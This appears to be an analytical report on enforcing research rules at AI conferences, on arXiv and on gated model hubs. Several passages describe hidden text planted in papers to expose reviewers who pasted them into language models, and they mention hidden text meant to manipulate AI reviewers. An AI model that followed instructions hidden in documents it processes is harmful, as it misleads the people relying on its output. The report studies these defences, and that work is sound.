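The random draw makes this figure believable. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method, points out that a detector based on style will repeatedly accuse the same innocent person if that person happens to write like a language model. With random phrases, the risk of a false accusation does not depend on anyone's style. Somebody at ICML also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

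The check caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 of the reviewers from its pool because more than half of each one's reviews had failed. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, whom authors must nominate to have their own papers reviewed. ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they were the nominated reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 had broken the same rule, but ICML rejected no papers because of them, since they were not the reciprocal reviewer for any submission.

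Agarwal and colleagues admit that the method is easy to evade, especially because word of it spread early in the review period. They think it may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses", in which a reviewer gives the file to a language model and pastes the answer into the form.

A survey after the conference suggests that ICML missed most violations. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, excluded reviewers whom ICML had already caught and found that 22.5% of respondents under Policy A admitted to using a language model. If these respondents were typical of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under that policy, about 2,400 more people broke the rule undetected, and ICML caught a little under a fifth of offenders. This estimate is rough because only 1,486 people answered the survey and because the hidden phrases could not have revealed some uses, such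 as tidying up one's own prose.

The ban changed reviewers' behaviour. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers who were happy with either policy to one of the two. A commercial detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written under Policy A and 35% under Policy B. Among surveyed reviewers who had avoided language models and explained why, 62% cited the policy as a reason.

However, the ban barely changed acceptance rates. When the organisers moved a random tenth of the papers that allowed Policy B to Policy A, 27.0% of them were accepted, compared with 26.5% of the rest. The ban may still be justified because it protects authors' confidentiality and trust. But it had little measurable effect on ICML's decisions despite a clear rule, a good test and a harsh penalty, so a similar regime for safety rules might also do little to reduce harm.

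### AI-written papers at NeurIPS and ICLR

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In 2026 the track's chairs required people to write these papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) announced in June that the chairs would reject 178 submissions, or 18.4% of the total, and ask for evidence that another 123 met the requirement.

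The chairs had no planted phrases to look for, so they used Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram divides a text into windows and flags each one it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags.

The result depends heavily on window size. At the default setting of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored 90% or more, compared with 12.7% for windows of about 100 words. A few AI-written sentences can be enough to trigger a long window, so the chairs chose the shorter one and accepted that it would miss more AI-written text. In a trial on ten papers that ChatGPT had written, all ten scored at least 90% with the default windows, and seven did with the shorter ones.

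The chairs rejected 77 papers solely because they scored at least 90%. They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% because an author had submitted several single-author papers or had another paper rejected. They also rejected 22 that scored at least 50% because their authors had denied using AI or left out the declaration. The 123 papers in the appeal group scored between 80% and 90% and had none of these aggravating circumstances. Their authors had until 15 June to provide a version history showing that they had worked out the substance before using AI and had checked the text afterwards. The chairs argued that the burden of documentation should fall on heavy users of AI instead of reviewers. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have reported how many of these authors succeeded.

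This evidence is weaker than ICML's because it rests on how the text reads. It still has some value, since no paper from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT came out, scored even 50%. But when the chairs tested whether the detector would tolerate permitted uses such as proofreading, they used passages from just ten papers, a very small sample given the stakes. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, one rejected researcher ran papers by the track's chairs through Pangram and got scores of 24% to 69%. Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing the window size, and none would have led to rejection if the author had declared some use of AI.

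ICLR was more careful with detectors. It allowed authors to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In November 2025 ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to pick out papers for closer inspection, and would act only on concrete evidence. That evidence was often a reference to a paper that did not exist. Software compared each reference with bibliographic databases and a web search, and at least three people then checked every suspect paper (ICLR, 2026). ICLR rejected all the confirmed cases and offered an appeal. It desk-rejected 779 papers that year for violations of every kind, but gives no separate figure for those involving AI.

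ICLR was more lenient with reviewers. Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, estimated that AI had written 21% of ICLR's reviews in full. ICLR ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had classified as entirely AI-generated, but left the chairs to judge the quality of those reviews.

### Why these rules were easier to enforce

Two of the four conditions hold about equally for rules on AI use and rules on harm, because the same papers pass through the same conference and losing a place in the programme hurts authors whatever the reason. The biggest difference is that a checker can see a planted phrase or an invented reference in the file, and two people who look at it will nearly always agree. But whether an image generator will do more harm than good depends on who uses it and what else is available to them, and people who agree on all of that may still weigh the harms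 differently.

Conferences have also chosen to harm some offenders' prospects elsewhere more than others'. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* provides for a list of people who have broken its rules, which ICML may share with other conferences and journals on request. If reviewers and authors collude, NeurIPS tells its sister conferences and the offenders' employers. By contrast, when a paper grossly violated its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS has in the past invited the author to resubmit.

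### Safety practices that a conference could check

Conferences could arguably punish safety failures too if they chose to. ICML's organisers could not see the breaches there until they planted the phrases. Invented references are easy to check, yet The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the detection company GPTZero found at least 100 of them in 51 accepted papers from NeurIPS 2025. How visible a breach is therefore depends partly on how hard conferences look for it. They have mostly put that effort into protecting peer review, whose failures harm them directly, whereas a dangerous paper mainly harms other people. ICML had 56 ethics reviewers in 2026, or one for every 440 submissions.

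The objection is largely right about specific practices, though not about predictions of harm. Conferences could check several things without asking anyone to forecast the future:

- Authors who describe a security flaw could send the chairs a dated copy of their report to the system's owner. Bengio and colleagues listed failure to warn the owner among the common problems of 2021, and security conferences already have ethics rules in this area.
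- Software could search every submission for datasets that their creators have withdrawn, as NeurIPS did late in the 2021 process.
- Authors who study people could supply the approval from their review board, or a record of an equivalent process where no board exists.
- If authors promise to restrict access to a model, somebody could open the download page before final acceptance and see whether the restriction is there.
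- If authors say that they tested a model for dangerous abilities, the chairs could require the results.

Anonymous review isn't much of an obstacle, because ICML already collects declarations of financial interest that reviewers cannot see and could handle a letter to a software company the same way. A conference could also use an existing penalty, accepting a paper on condition that the authors supply whatever is missing. NeurIPS did this with eight papers in 2021, and all of them were eventually accepted.

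Rules like these would require particular steps, which authors could take without making anything safer. Unless the rule included a waiting period, a team could report a flaw one day and post the paper the next. A team could also restrict access to a model and then approve every request. Many teams also release their models long before a conference makes its decision. If a team followed every step and its result was still dangerous, the conference would again have to rely on the judgement of ethics reviewers, who often disagree.

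### Punishing co-authors

Rejecting a paper for one author's misconduct also punishes the others. ICML's 24,661 submissions had 76,159 different authors, so the average paper had at least three. If the 497 rejected papers were typical, they had more than 1,500 names on them, although only 398 reviewers had broken the rule. ICML's written policy allows much harsher penalties. The conference may reject every submission by a reviewer who neglects their duties, regardless of merit. If a paper contains hidden text meant to manipulate AI reviewers, all of its authors could lose all of their submissions, whether or not they knew about the text.

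Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues present this in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* as a way to make senior researchers take responsibility. They urge group leaders, whose names may be on many papers, to work closely with every contributor. They also argue that authors benefit from other people's reviewing and owe some in return. NeurIPS made a similar case in 2025, when it called submission a "partnership" between authors and the conference.

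These replies are more convincing for papers than for reviews. Co-authors can read a paper before it is submitted, and ICML expects all of them to approve the final version. But they can't supervise one another's reviews, which are confidential. They can only nominate a reliable reviewer, and a PhD student on a professor's paper may have little say in that choice. A collective penalty for failing to report a security flaw would therefore be fairer than the one ICML imposed, because every co-author would know that the paper described a flaw and could ask whether anyone had reported it.

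Other critics dislike the hidden text itself, which NeurIPS also used in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that setting a trap for reviewers damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer had initially rejected a paper because he believed its authors had planted the text, so the method can put innocent authors at risk. The NeurIPS organisers replied that they were telling every reviewer who noticed the text not to hold it against the paper. Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML scheme, reported "overwhelming support" for it.

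The answers to the ICML survey were more mixed. Several respondents praised the scheme but thought it was already obsolete. Some argued that rules nobody can enforce "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", while others wanted a complete ban even if some people would break it. Kim and colleagues had excluded the reviewers whom ICML caught, who would presumably have viewed the scheme less favorably.

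## What preprint servers screen for

A paper that a conference rejects may already be public on arXiv. A refusal by arXiv would come earlier and could keep the paper from readers, at least for a while. arXiv refuses some papers and has become much stricter in the past year, but its moderators mostly screen out work that isn't proper research. Its published rules contain no test for whether someone could use a paper to cause harm.

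### How a paper gets onto arXiv

Before posting in one of arXiv's subject areas for the first time, an author usually needs an endorsement from an established author in that area. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the area, counting only those submitted between three months and five years ago. arXiv asks them to know the newcomer or look at the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject, but doesn't expect them to read it in detail or verify the results. Some newcomers can skip this step. In mathematics, for example, arXiv offers automatic endorsement to people who have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to its help page *Math Endorsement*.

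Staff check that each submission meets technical requirements, and volunteer moderators check its subject and scholarly character. arXiv's page for *Volunteer Moderators* describes a typical day as checking 10 papers in about 10 minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes online. To stop a dangerous paper, a moderator would therefore have to notice the danger in about a minute and then intervene.

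The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in *Nature*, said that nearly 300 moderators were handling about 1,000 papers a day in October and had a backlog of nearly 4,000, or about four days' work.

A moderator who sees a problem can move the paper to another category or recommend against posting it. arXiv may also tell an author to build up a conventional publication record first. Authors can appeal, and according to *Appealing a moderation decision*, other moderators settle most appeals within two weeks. Their decision is final, and arXiv gives no detailed explanation. The chair of the subject section may look at unusual cases, but is highly unlikely to overrule a moderator on a paper's content.

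### What the rules cover

arXiv's published grounds for declining a paper include poor presentation, a lack of originality, plagiarism, falsified data and breach of copyright. Moderators may also turn away coursework, research proposals and political news. arXiv even has a policy on offensive pictures, which discusses a photograph from a magazine of female nudes that image-processing researchers long used as a test image. It has no comparable policy on papers that explain how to break into computers or make a pathogen spread more easily.

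arXiv could still refuse such a paper, because its list of grounds is not exhaustive and it reserves the right to decline anything. It has also screened more carefully when public health was at stake: *Is preprint the future of science?* (2021) mentions extra checks on COVID-19 papers. But general discretion is a poor way to enforce a norm. Authors can't tell what they should leave out, and a moderator who is an expert in, say, optimisation has no published guidance on recognising a dangerous result.

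### Stricter rules since October 2025

arXiv has tightened its rules mainly because language models have made it easy to produce papers that waste moderators' time. In *Attention Authors* (2025), posted on 31 October, it announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, 404 Media reported, and authors now had to provide proof of peer review. arXiv maintained that this was not really a new rule, as The Decoder noted, because it had never officially accepted either type of paper and moderators had let some in at their discretion.

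The change makes a conference's rejection matter much more for position papers. An author whose position paper was among the 178 that NeurIPS rejected in June can't post it in arXiv's computer science section until another venue accepts it. Ordinary research papers don't need prior acceptance.

On 21 January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an institutional email address as sufficient endorsement for newcomers. Ralph Wijers, who then chaired its editorial council, linked the change to a rising number of fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Some evidence supported the focus on newcomers. arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Data & Society that rejection rates had climbed sharply since 2023, and that most of the increase came from new submitters. The change makes it harder for honest newcomers to submit if they don't know anyone in the field.

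In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired the computer science section, announced the harshest rule, a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had written. His examples, as reported by 404 Media, included invented references and a leftover note to fill in a table with real numbers. Authors may still use language models if they report significant use and take responsibility for the result.

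According to The Next Web, a moderator must find the evidence and a section chair must confirm it before the penalty applies. The author can then appeal. Dietterich said that after the year-long ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue would have to accept the author's papers before arXiv would take them. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026), in which the peer-review condition would apply in "a number of cases", depending on the offence, and would typically end after three papers.

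arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible for a paper's content. Sigurðsson made exceptions for people whose names were added without their knowledge and for collaborations of thousands, which arXiv would trust to identify and discipline the member responsible.

### Whether arXiv can police the ban

Zhao and colleagues (2026), who included Ginsparg, measured the problem in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers for citations of work that doesn't exist. Their estimates for 2025, which *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises, vary a good deal between collections:

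| Collection | Share of references that were invented |
|---|---|
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central (biomedical articles) | 0.27% |
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| SSRN (mostly social science preprints) | 1.91% |

That comes to about 147,000 invented references in one year. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of the non-existent citations in arXiv submissions got past moderation. Moderators were not systematically checking reference lists at the time, but they rejected a disproportionate share of the papers with invented references, probably because those papers had other faults. The estimate therefore measures how much ordinary screening missed, and is weak evidence of how well arXiv can detect invented references when it looks for them. arXiv now uses software to flag suspect papers and accepts complaints from readers.

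Handling violations may be harder than detecting them. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, pointed out that thousands of papers a year would qualify for a ban. arXiv staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If they pursued only a few, authors would have little reason to change. Anna Abalkina, another research integrity specialist, welcomed the ban anyway, because the field had "a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms".

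I think both are right, but about different people. Losing arXiv for a year is serious for a working researcher, so even a modest chance of a ban could be enough to make them check their references, but a ban would not matter to an invented person. engrXiv, a small engineering server, reported in *ai slop* (2025) that its submissions had grown from about 60 a month to nearly 200, often from "independent researchers" who might not exist.

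arXiv doesn't appear to have published how many people it has banned. 澎湃新闻 reported that it banned a group of authors in May over invented references, but gave no number and may have been describing the announcement itself. Without a count, nobody outside arXiv can tell how far Richardson's worry has come true.

The requirement for prior peer review also depends on reviewers catching what moderators miss. Zhao and colleagues traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had suspect references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

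In October arXiv began limiting how many papers each person can submit, in addition to judging them. The limit is two a month and three in progress, and Avasthi (2026) points out that refused papers count towards the total. Boboris called the limit a stopgap and wrote that September's submissions had led to almost 9,000 requests for support. The limit applies to whoever uploads the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit.

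Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October. But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, after growing by roughly a third since the summer. The author cap may have slowed the growth, though one month is not enough data to tell.

### bioRxiv and medRxiv

bioRxiv, for biology, and medRxiv, for medicine, do screen for harm. Both reject material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk, according to *Is preprint the future of science?*. A history of the two servers by people who run them, *The Story behind the Science*, describes a "do no harm" policy of declining papers that might jeopardise public health measures. Screeners can also class a submission as BAPR, meaning "better after peer review". This is a refusal for now, and leaves the decision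 to a journal with more time and expertise.

During the pandemic, the servers' managers worried that weak studies would set off runs on common medicines. They were receiving dubious papers predicting, from computer modelling alone, that some drug or alternative remedy would treat COVID-19. They decided to exclude all such papers unless laboratory work supported the predictions. The rule must have excluded some correct predictions, but screeners could apply it quickly, without estimating whether a particular paper would cause a panic. Scientists and clinicians generally approved of the rule.

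Most misuse is harder to recognise. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm, and a screener may need specialist knowledge to see how. In 2017, *Preprinting Microbiology* called on preprint servers to adopt transparent policies for DURC, and *Ten simple rules to consider regarding preprint submission* described bioRxiv's check as a "cursory human review". The servers have since formalised their policies, but neither appears to have published how many papers it has declined over biosecurity. This makes it hard to tell whether their screeners catch much or the policies mainly discourage authors from submitting such work.

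A team that has trained an AI model on biological data can also often choose between a server with a biosecurity policy and one without, because arXiv has a section for quantitative biology. In 2022, *Biosecurity in an age of open science* compared the public policies of arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv and found that all three screened submissions before posting, but for different things. It also cited an analysis that found only 68% of preprint servers did any screening before posting a paper.

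### Why preprints weaken other refusals

An author whose paper is already on arXiv keeps many of its readers even if a conference rejects it. In AI, the author may keep some of the prestige as well. Richardson argued that arXiv is taking over part of the role of journals and conferences in computer science, where a complete paper on the server "can itself be a status-conferring accomplishment". A preprint therefore raises *O*, the value of the outside option in the inequality given earlier, and reduces the loss from a conference's refusal.

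When a paper is posted as a preprint before review, the conference acts too late to keep the information private. An ethics reviewer at NeurIPS who reads a submission in July may be looking at a paper that has been public for months. If the conference then accepts the paper on condition that its authors remove a dataset or a passage, the earlier preprint stays available. arXiv treats posted papers as a permanent part of the scholarly record and considers requests for removal only when the submitter had no legal right to license the work. It may withdraw papers that violate its policies, but these don't mention misuse, so a conference's finding of serious risk wouldn't clearly be grounds for withdrawal.

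A refusal by arXiv is easy to get around. arXiv tells people who can't get an endorsement that they can post on their own website or submit to a journal. According to 澎湃新闻, Natalie Khalil, founder of an AI peer-review company, told *Nature* that papers arXiv rejects will move to other platforms and become somebody else's problem. Authors can also put a method in a public code repository, and people who want to use it may not need the paper.

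A refusal from arXiv hurts some authors more than others. An unknown student may lose nearly all their readers, because colleagues find new work through arXiv's daily listings. A large AI company would lose very few. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper on its own website, and researchers discussed it for months. arXiv therefore has the least influence over the laboratories with the most capable models, though it might have more over academics who publish attacks on those models.

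### Declarations, referrals and delays

arXiv could add a few factual questions to its submission form at almost no cost to moderators. It could ask whether a paper describes a working attack on a system in use, and if so, when the authors told the owner. Many authors would answer carelessly, as they do on conference checklists. But a false statement about a date or a letter is something that a reader could later expose, and arXiv already bans authors for failing to check what they submit.

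Referring suspicious papers to specialists would take more work, because dangerous papers are probably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one submission in 10,000 is seriously dangerous, and that software catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. At October's volume, it would flag about 850 papers a month, of which three or four would be dangerous. Reviewing each flagged paper for half an hour would take over 420 hours, compared with roughly 700 hours for a one-minute look at every submission. arXiv would also have to recruit people who could judge the flagged papers.

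Better software would reduce that burden, but arXiv has struggled to introduce any. Dietterich said in October that arXiv was testing moderation tools based on language models but was still a long way from using them. Sigurðsson said that most of the work lies in testing a tool and building it into the system, and that tools quickly go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt. arXiv could more realistically start with computer security and quantitative biology, and refer only papers whose authors answered "yes" to one of the questions on the form.

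A short delay might be the most useful penalty. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that good papers already wait days or weeks because of the flood of submissions. Holding a few flagged papers for two weeks would therefore hardly be unusual. arXiv could show the date it received each paper so that authors wouldn't lose credit for being first. The delay would help only if somebody used the time, for example to fix a flaw, and the authors did not post the paper elsewhere in the meantime.

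Open-science advocates have a reasonable objection to any extra gate. Avasthi complains that moderators' spare time now sets the pace at which science enters the record. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) makes a more formal case for a server without peer review. In its model, a share *s* of papers repeats an AI's mistaken conclusion, and each of the other papers, written with care, is right with probability *q*. A summary that follows the majority of all the papers is correct when (1 − *s*) × *q* is more than one half, or equivalently when

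*s* < 1 − 1/(2*q*)

If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the summary stays correct until 37.5% of papers repeat the AI's mistake. If reviewers accept all the papers that agree with the AI but only half of those that disagree, the limit falls to about 17%. The model is simple, but it shows how a filter that removes unpopular findings along with bad papers could leave readers worse informed. *AI-Augmented Research* concedes that a flood of AI-written papers threatens an open server too.

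A misuse rule would do much less damage of this kind if it covered few papers, required submitters to provide facts, and ended in a delay. Blocking whole topics would be less work for moderators. SocArXiv, a social science server, tried something similar to cope with low-quality submissions when it paused new papers about AI for 90 days, with exceptions for work that journals had accepted and for empirical research on AI in society. If arXiv did the same with papers on attacks against AI systems, it would also shut out researchers trying to defend those systems.

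## Gated model weights and who grants access

Conferences and arXiv check the people who publish work, but model hubs also allow checks on the people who want to use it. Users can download a gated model's files only after accepting terms or getting a request approved. Hugging Face supplies the gating software, but the developer who uploads the model decides whether to use it, what the terms are and whom to let in.

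### From request to download

The procedure in Hugging Face's *Gated models* has five steps:

1. The developer opens the model's settings and switches on access requests. Until then the model has no gate.
2. The developer chooses automatic or manual approval. Automatic is the default.
3. A user logs in, opens the model's page in a browser and sees the terms. To go on, the user must agree to share a username and email address with the developer, who can also ask for other details, such as an employer, a country or an intended use.
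4. Under automatic approval, the user gets access at once. Under manual approval, the request waits until the developer accepts or rejects it.
5. The user downloads the files.

The check therefore happens once, before the download. The developer can withdraw access later, without notice, but this only blocks further downloads.

On Hugging Face's sample form, users promise not to run experiments that harm people and choose "Research", "Education" or "Other" as their purpose. The developer receives the answers, but Hugging Face describes no check on whether they are true. It does let developers automatically exclude users in the European Union based on their IP address. An IP address shows roughly where a connection comes from, but a hub has no comparable way to check what someone intends to do with a model.

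Even with manual approval, developers can approve users with a script, so a person may never read the request. Hugging Face gives Meta's Llama 2 as an example of a model whose users had to apply on the developer's own website. Under Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, an organisation can also put several models behind a single request, and an approved user gets every model in the collection, including any added later. Someone approved for a harmless model could therefore receive a much more capable one the following year without a new check.

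Users sometimes expect Hugging Face to resolve problems with access to gated models. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao asked the company to unlock a model because Meta had already approved the request on its own site. In a similar forum thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, another user explained that Meta's employees make these decisions and that, in principle, Hugging Face doesn't intervene. This fits the official documentation, which states that developers have "complete control" over access.

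### Gate, licence and acceptable-use policy

People often confuse a model's access gate, licence and acceptable-use policy, partly because a user may see all three on the same page. The gate controls who can download the files from that page. The licence gives legal permission to copy, change and share the model. The acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses, such as writing malware or harassing people, and a developer can put it in the licence or publish it separately.

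*Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025) records the release terms of 45 models used in medicine or as a base for medical models. Three of its examples are below, along with two general-purpose models.

| Model | Gate | Licence | Where the limits on use are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prov-GigaPath (pathology) | Yes | Apache 2.0, permissive | In the access form |
| Merlin (medical imaging) | No | MIT, permissive | No limits in a gate or licence |
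| Virchow2 (pathology) | Yes | Non-commercial, no adapted versions | In the licence |
| Apertus 1.5 | Yes | Apache 2.0, permissive | In a separate policy |
| Llama | Yes | Meta's own | In a policy that is part of the licence |

Prov-GigaPath was the only gated model among the 16 in the medical study that had an approved open-source licence. Its access form limits users to research, but its licence does not. A company that got the files from someone else could reasonably argue that it had never agreed to the limit.

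Apertus 1.5 is a gated model built by a group of Swiss public institutions. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gate records each user's agreement to the acceptable-use policy and gives the developers a way to send updates to people who deploy the model. The paper doesn't describe any selection of users. A contact list is a modest safety measure, but it would let the developers warn people about a serious fault.

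The record of assent matters legally. According to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a permissive licence needs no one's agreement because it only grants rights. A policy that restricts people needs their consent, or at least proper notice, and US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Having users click "agree" at a gate helps show that they consented or had notice.

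The Apache licence deliberately gives users broad rights without conditions, and Chae and colleagues argue that it often overrides a separate policy that tries to take some of those rights back. They also doubt that copyright covers model weights at all. If it doesn't, any licence that depends on copyright would be weaker. Xu and colleagues don't claim that their documents are legally sufficient.

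Licence terms can also be lost when developers build on one another's models. Alkaeed and colleagues found that one version of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, has an Apache licence even though it derives from one of Meta's Llama models, whose licence adds conditions. A second medical model built on HuatuoGPT-o1 also has an Apache licence. A hospital that read only the latest licence would not learn about Meta's terms.

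### How common gates and use restrictions are

Gated models made up 3.6% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, up from roughly zero before 2023. Models that required users to accept conditions accounted for 2.4% of downloads, and models that also asked for information accounted for another 1.2%. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They hired annotators to examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads.

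This figure probably understates how much gates matter for the most capable models. Much of the traffic on Hugging Face comes from software that automatically downloads small, old models. Groups that repackage other developers' models also accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and some of their users may never have seen the original gate. Gates are much more common in medicine, where Alkaeed and colleagues found them on 19 of 45 models (42%), though they counted each model equally, regardless of how often it was downloaded.

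Restrictions on use are more common than gates, though most models have none. Chae and colleagues found that, of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026, 61.4% had permissive licences and 17.8% had custom licences that included use terms. Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, had a separate policy mentioned in their documentation. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the list, but neither their licences nor their descriptions on the hub mention it, and a user could follow every link on a model's page without learning that the policy exists.

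In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) checked 1.7 million models and found that just under 650,000 had licences and more than a million had none. Of the licensed models, about 12% had licences that restricted how people could use them, and 61.5% had standard open-source licences.

It isn't clear that use restrictions are spreading. Longpre and colleagues write that open-use licences are being replaced mainly by licences with acceptable-use policies, but in their own yearly figures the share of downloads under such licences fell from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Developers can also change their licence terms between releases. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model and then released R1, which attracted far more attention, under the MIT licence.

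### Whether anyone enforces the terms

Many developers evidently want these clauses. McDuff and colleagues ran a free website that generates licences with a choice of restrictions, and people used it to make 308 licences in 14 months. But the researchers describe tools for tracking whether users keep to the terms as "severely lacking", and note that nobody has tested the clauses in court.

A breach usually happens out of sight. Software can scan public code to find projects that use a particular model, but it can't easily show what they use the model for. McDuff and colleagues suggest putting identifying marks into models and their output, and setting up a public forum for complaints. A mark could help link a fake video to a model once someone had noticed the video, but it wouldn't help with a model that a person runs privately and whose output never becomes public.

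In the best-known alleged breach, people in China reportedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence expressly forbids. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite these reports in *Beyond the Binary* as a sign that licence terms offer limited protection. Even if Meta could prove such a breach, it would have little chance of making a foreign army stop.

Use clauses probably work better on ordinary companies than on anonymous users. A firm that builds a product on Llama has customers, lawyers and an address, and its rivals may be happy to report it, so both *p*, the chance of detection, and *L*, the loss, in the earlier inequality are reasonably high. Both are close to zero for an anonymous user with a downloaded copy, who can't lose access to files already on their own computer.

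### One request, three users

Suppose a developer gates a model that produces realistic pictures of faces. To request access, applicants must fill in a form with their institution and purpose, and promise not to imitate real people without their consent.

A casual user who might misuse the model on a whim can fill in the form in a minute and, under automatic approval, get the files immediately. Having to log in and share an email address may deter a few such people, but there seem to be no measurements of how many. Under manual approval, the developer could reject empty or silly answers, and a wait of two or three days would probably deter more people than the form does.

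Under automatic approval, an applicant with a false identity gets access immediately because nobody reads the answers. How much manual approval helps depends on how carefully the developer checks applicants. A developer who only reads the form will accept any plausible story, but one who writes to the applicant's university, or looks for the applicant on its website, will catch cruder lies. At two minutes per request, checking 10,000 requests would take over 330 hours. Developers of popular models therefore have a strong reason to automate the decision, which brings back much of the weakness of automatic approval.

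The third user is a real researcher who gives truthful answers, gets approved and later passes the files to a friend. Neither kind of approval prevents this. The developer can download a list of everyone who requested access, with names, email addresses and dates. But everyone on it received the same files, so if a copy turns up elsewhere, the developer can't tell from the list or the files which of hundreds or thousands of people shared it.

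A gate is therefore most useful against people who would misuse a model only if doing so were effortless. That has some value, since a lot of harassment is impulsive, but even these people can pick a different model. The forum user who explained Meta's role to a frustrated applicant added that other models were available "if you look for them". Özcan and colleagues likewise note that developers have no common standard for deciding what is safe to release, so one company can publish freely what another considers too dangerous.

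### The LLaMA leak

Meta's first LLaMA models had a stricter gate than most models on Hugging Face have now. In February 2023 Meta announced the four models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence. People applied directly to Meta, which considered requests case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Copies spread over a file-sharing network, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops.

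The approval process may have turned away many unsuitable applicants, but one leak was enough to make that irrelevant. Suppose each approved user has a small chance *r* of passing on the files, independently of the others. With *n* approved users, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If each approved user has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), the chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 users, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. Much better vetting might reduce each user's chance to 0.01%, which would lower the overall chance to about 1% with 100 users and 10% with 1,000, but still leave it at 39% with 5,000. Careful approval can plausibly protect a model that a few hundred people need, but it is a poor way to protect one that Meta hoped the whole field would study.

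The formula treats a leak after a day and a leak after a year as equally bad, but the later leak is less bad if others use the delay to prepare, as Whittlestone and Ovadya had hoped. LLaMA's weights leaked about a week after their gated release.

Meta released Llama 2 much more widely that July and allowed most commercial use. Users still had to fill in a form, but Meta was no longer trying to keep the weights within a small group of researchers. The form was probably useful mainly because people had to accept the licence, including its acceptable-use policy, before downloading.

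### Stronger checks on identity

Medical researchers already accept far stricter access rules for data. Alkaeed and colleagues list several collections of hospital records open only to credentialed users, who must verify their identity, complete training in research on human subjects and sign a data use agreement. One of these collections, MIMIC-IV, covers 364,627 patients. For some genetic data, a committee has to approve each request. Researchers have trained many medical models on such records, so these requirements haven't prevented the research, although they may have kept some researchers from taking part.

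Biosecurity specialists want something similar for AI models that can help design proteins or genomes. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiered access in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Developers would first rate how dangerous a tool could be, then set criteria for who may use it and how to verify them. The proposal drew on interviews with more than 20 experts and addresses hosting services and funders as well as developers, according to NTI's announcement, *AIxBio*. Low-risk tools need no gate, as noted in slides on the National Academies website. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans to use tiers in its system for pandemic research, with stricter verification for riskier capabilities.

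*Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows its design from banks, which must identify their customers and then watch for suspicious transactions. It has three layers:

- A research institution vouches for its own staff and accepts responsibility for vetting them.
- Software screens what the model produces, for example by comparing a new genetic sequence with known ones and predicting its function.
- The provider watches each user's activity over time for patterns that don't fit the stated research.

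The first layer improves on an ordinary gate because it gives someone other than the user something to lose. A university that vouched for a careless researcher could lose access for its whole staff, so it would have a reason to vouch selectively and keep paying attention. The university can also dismiss its staff, which a model developer can't.

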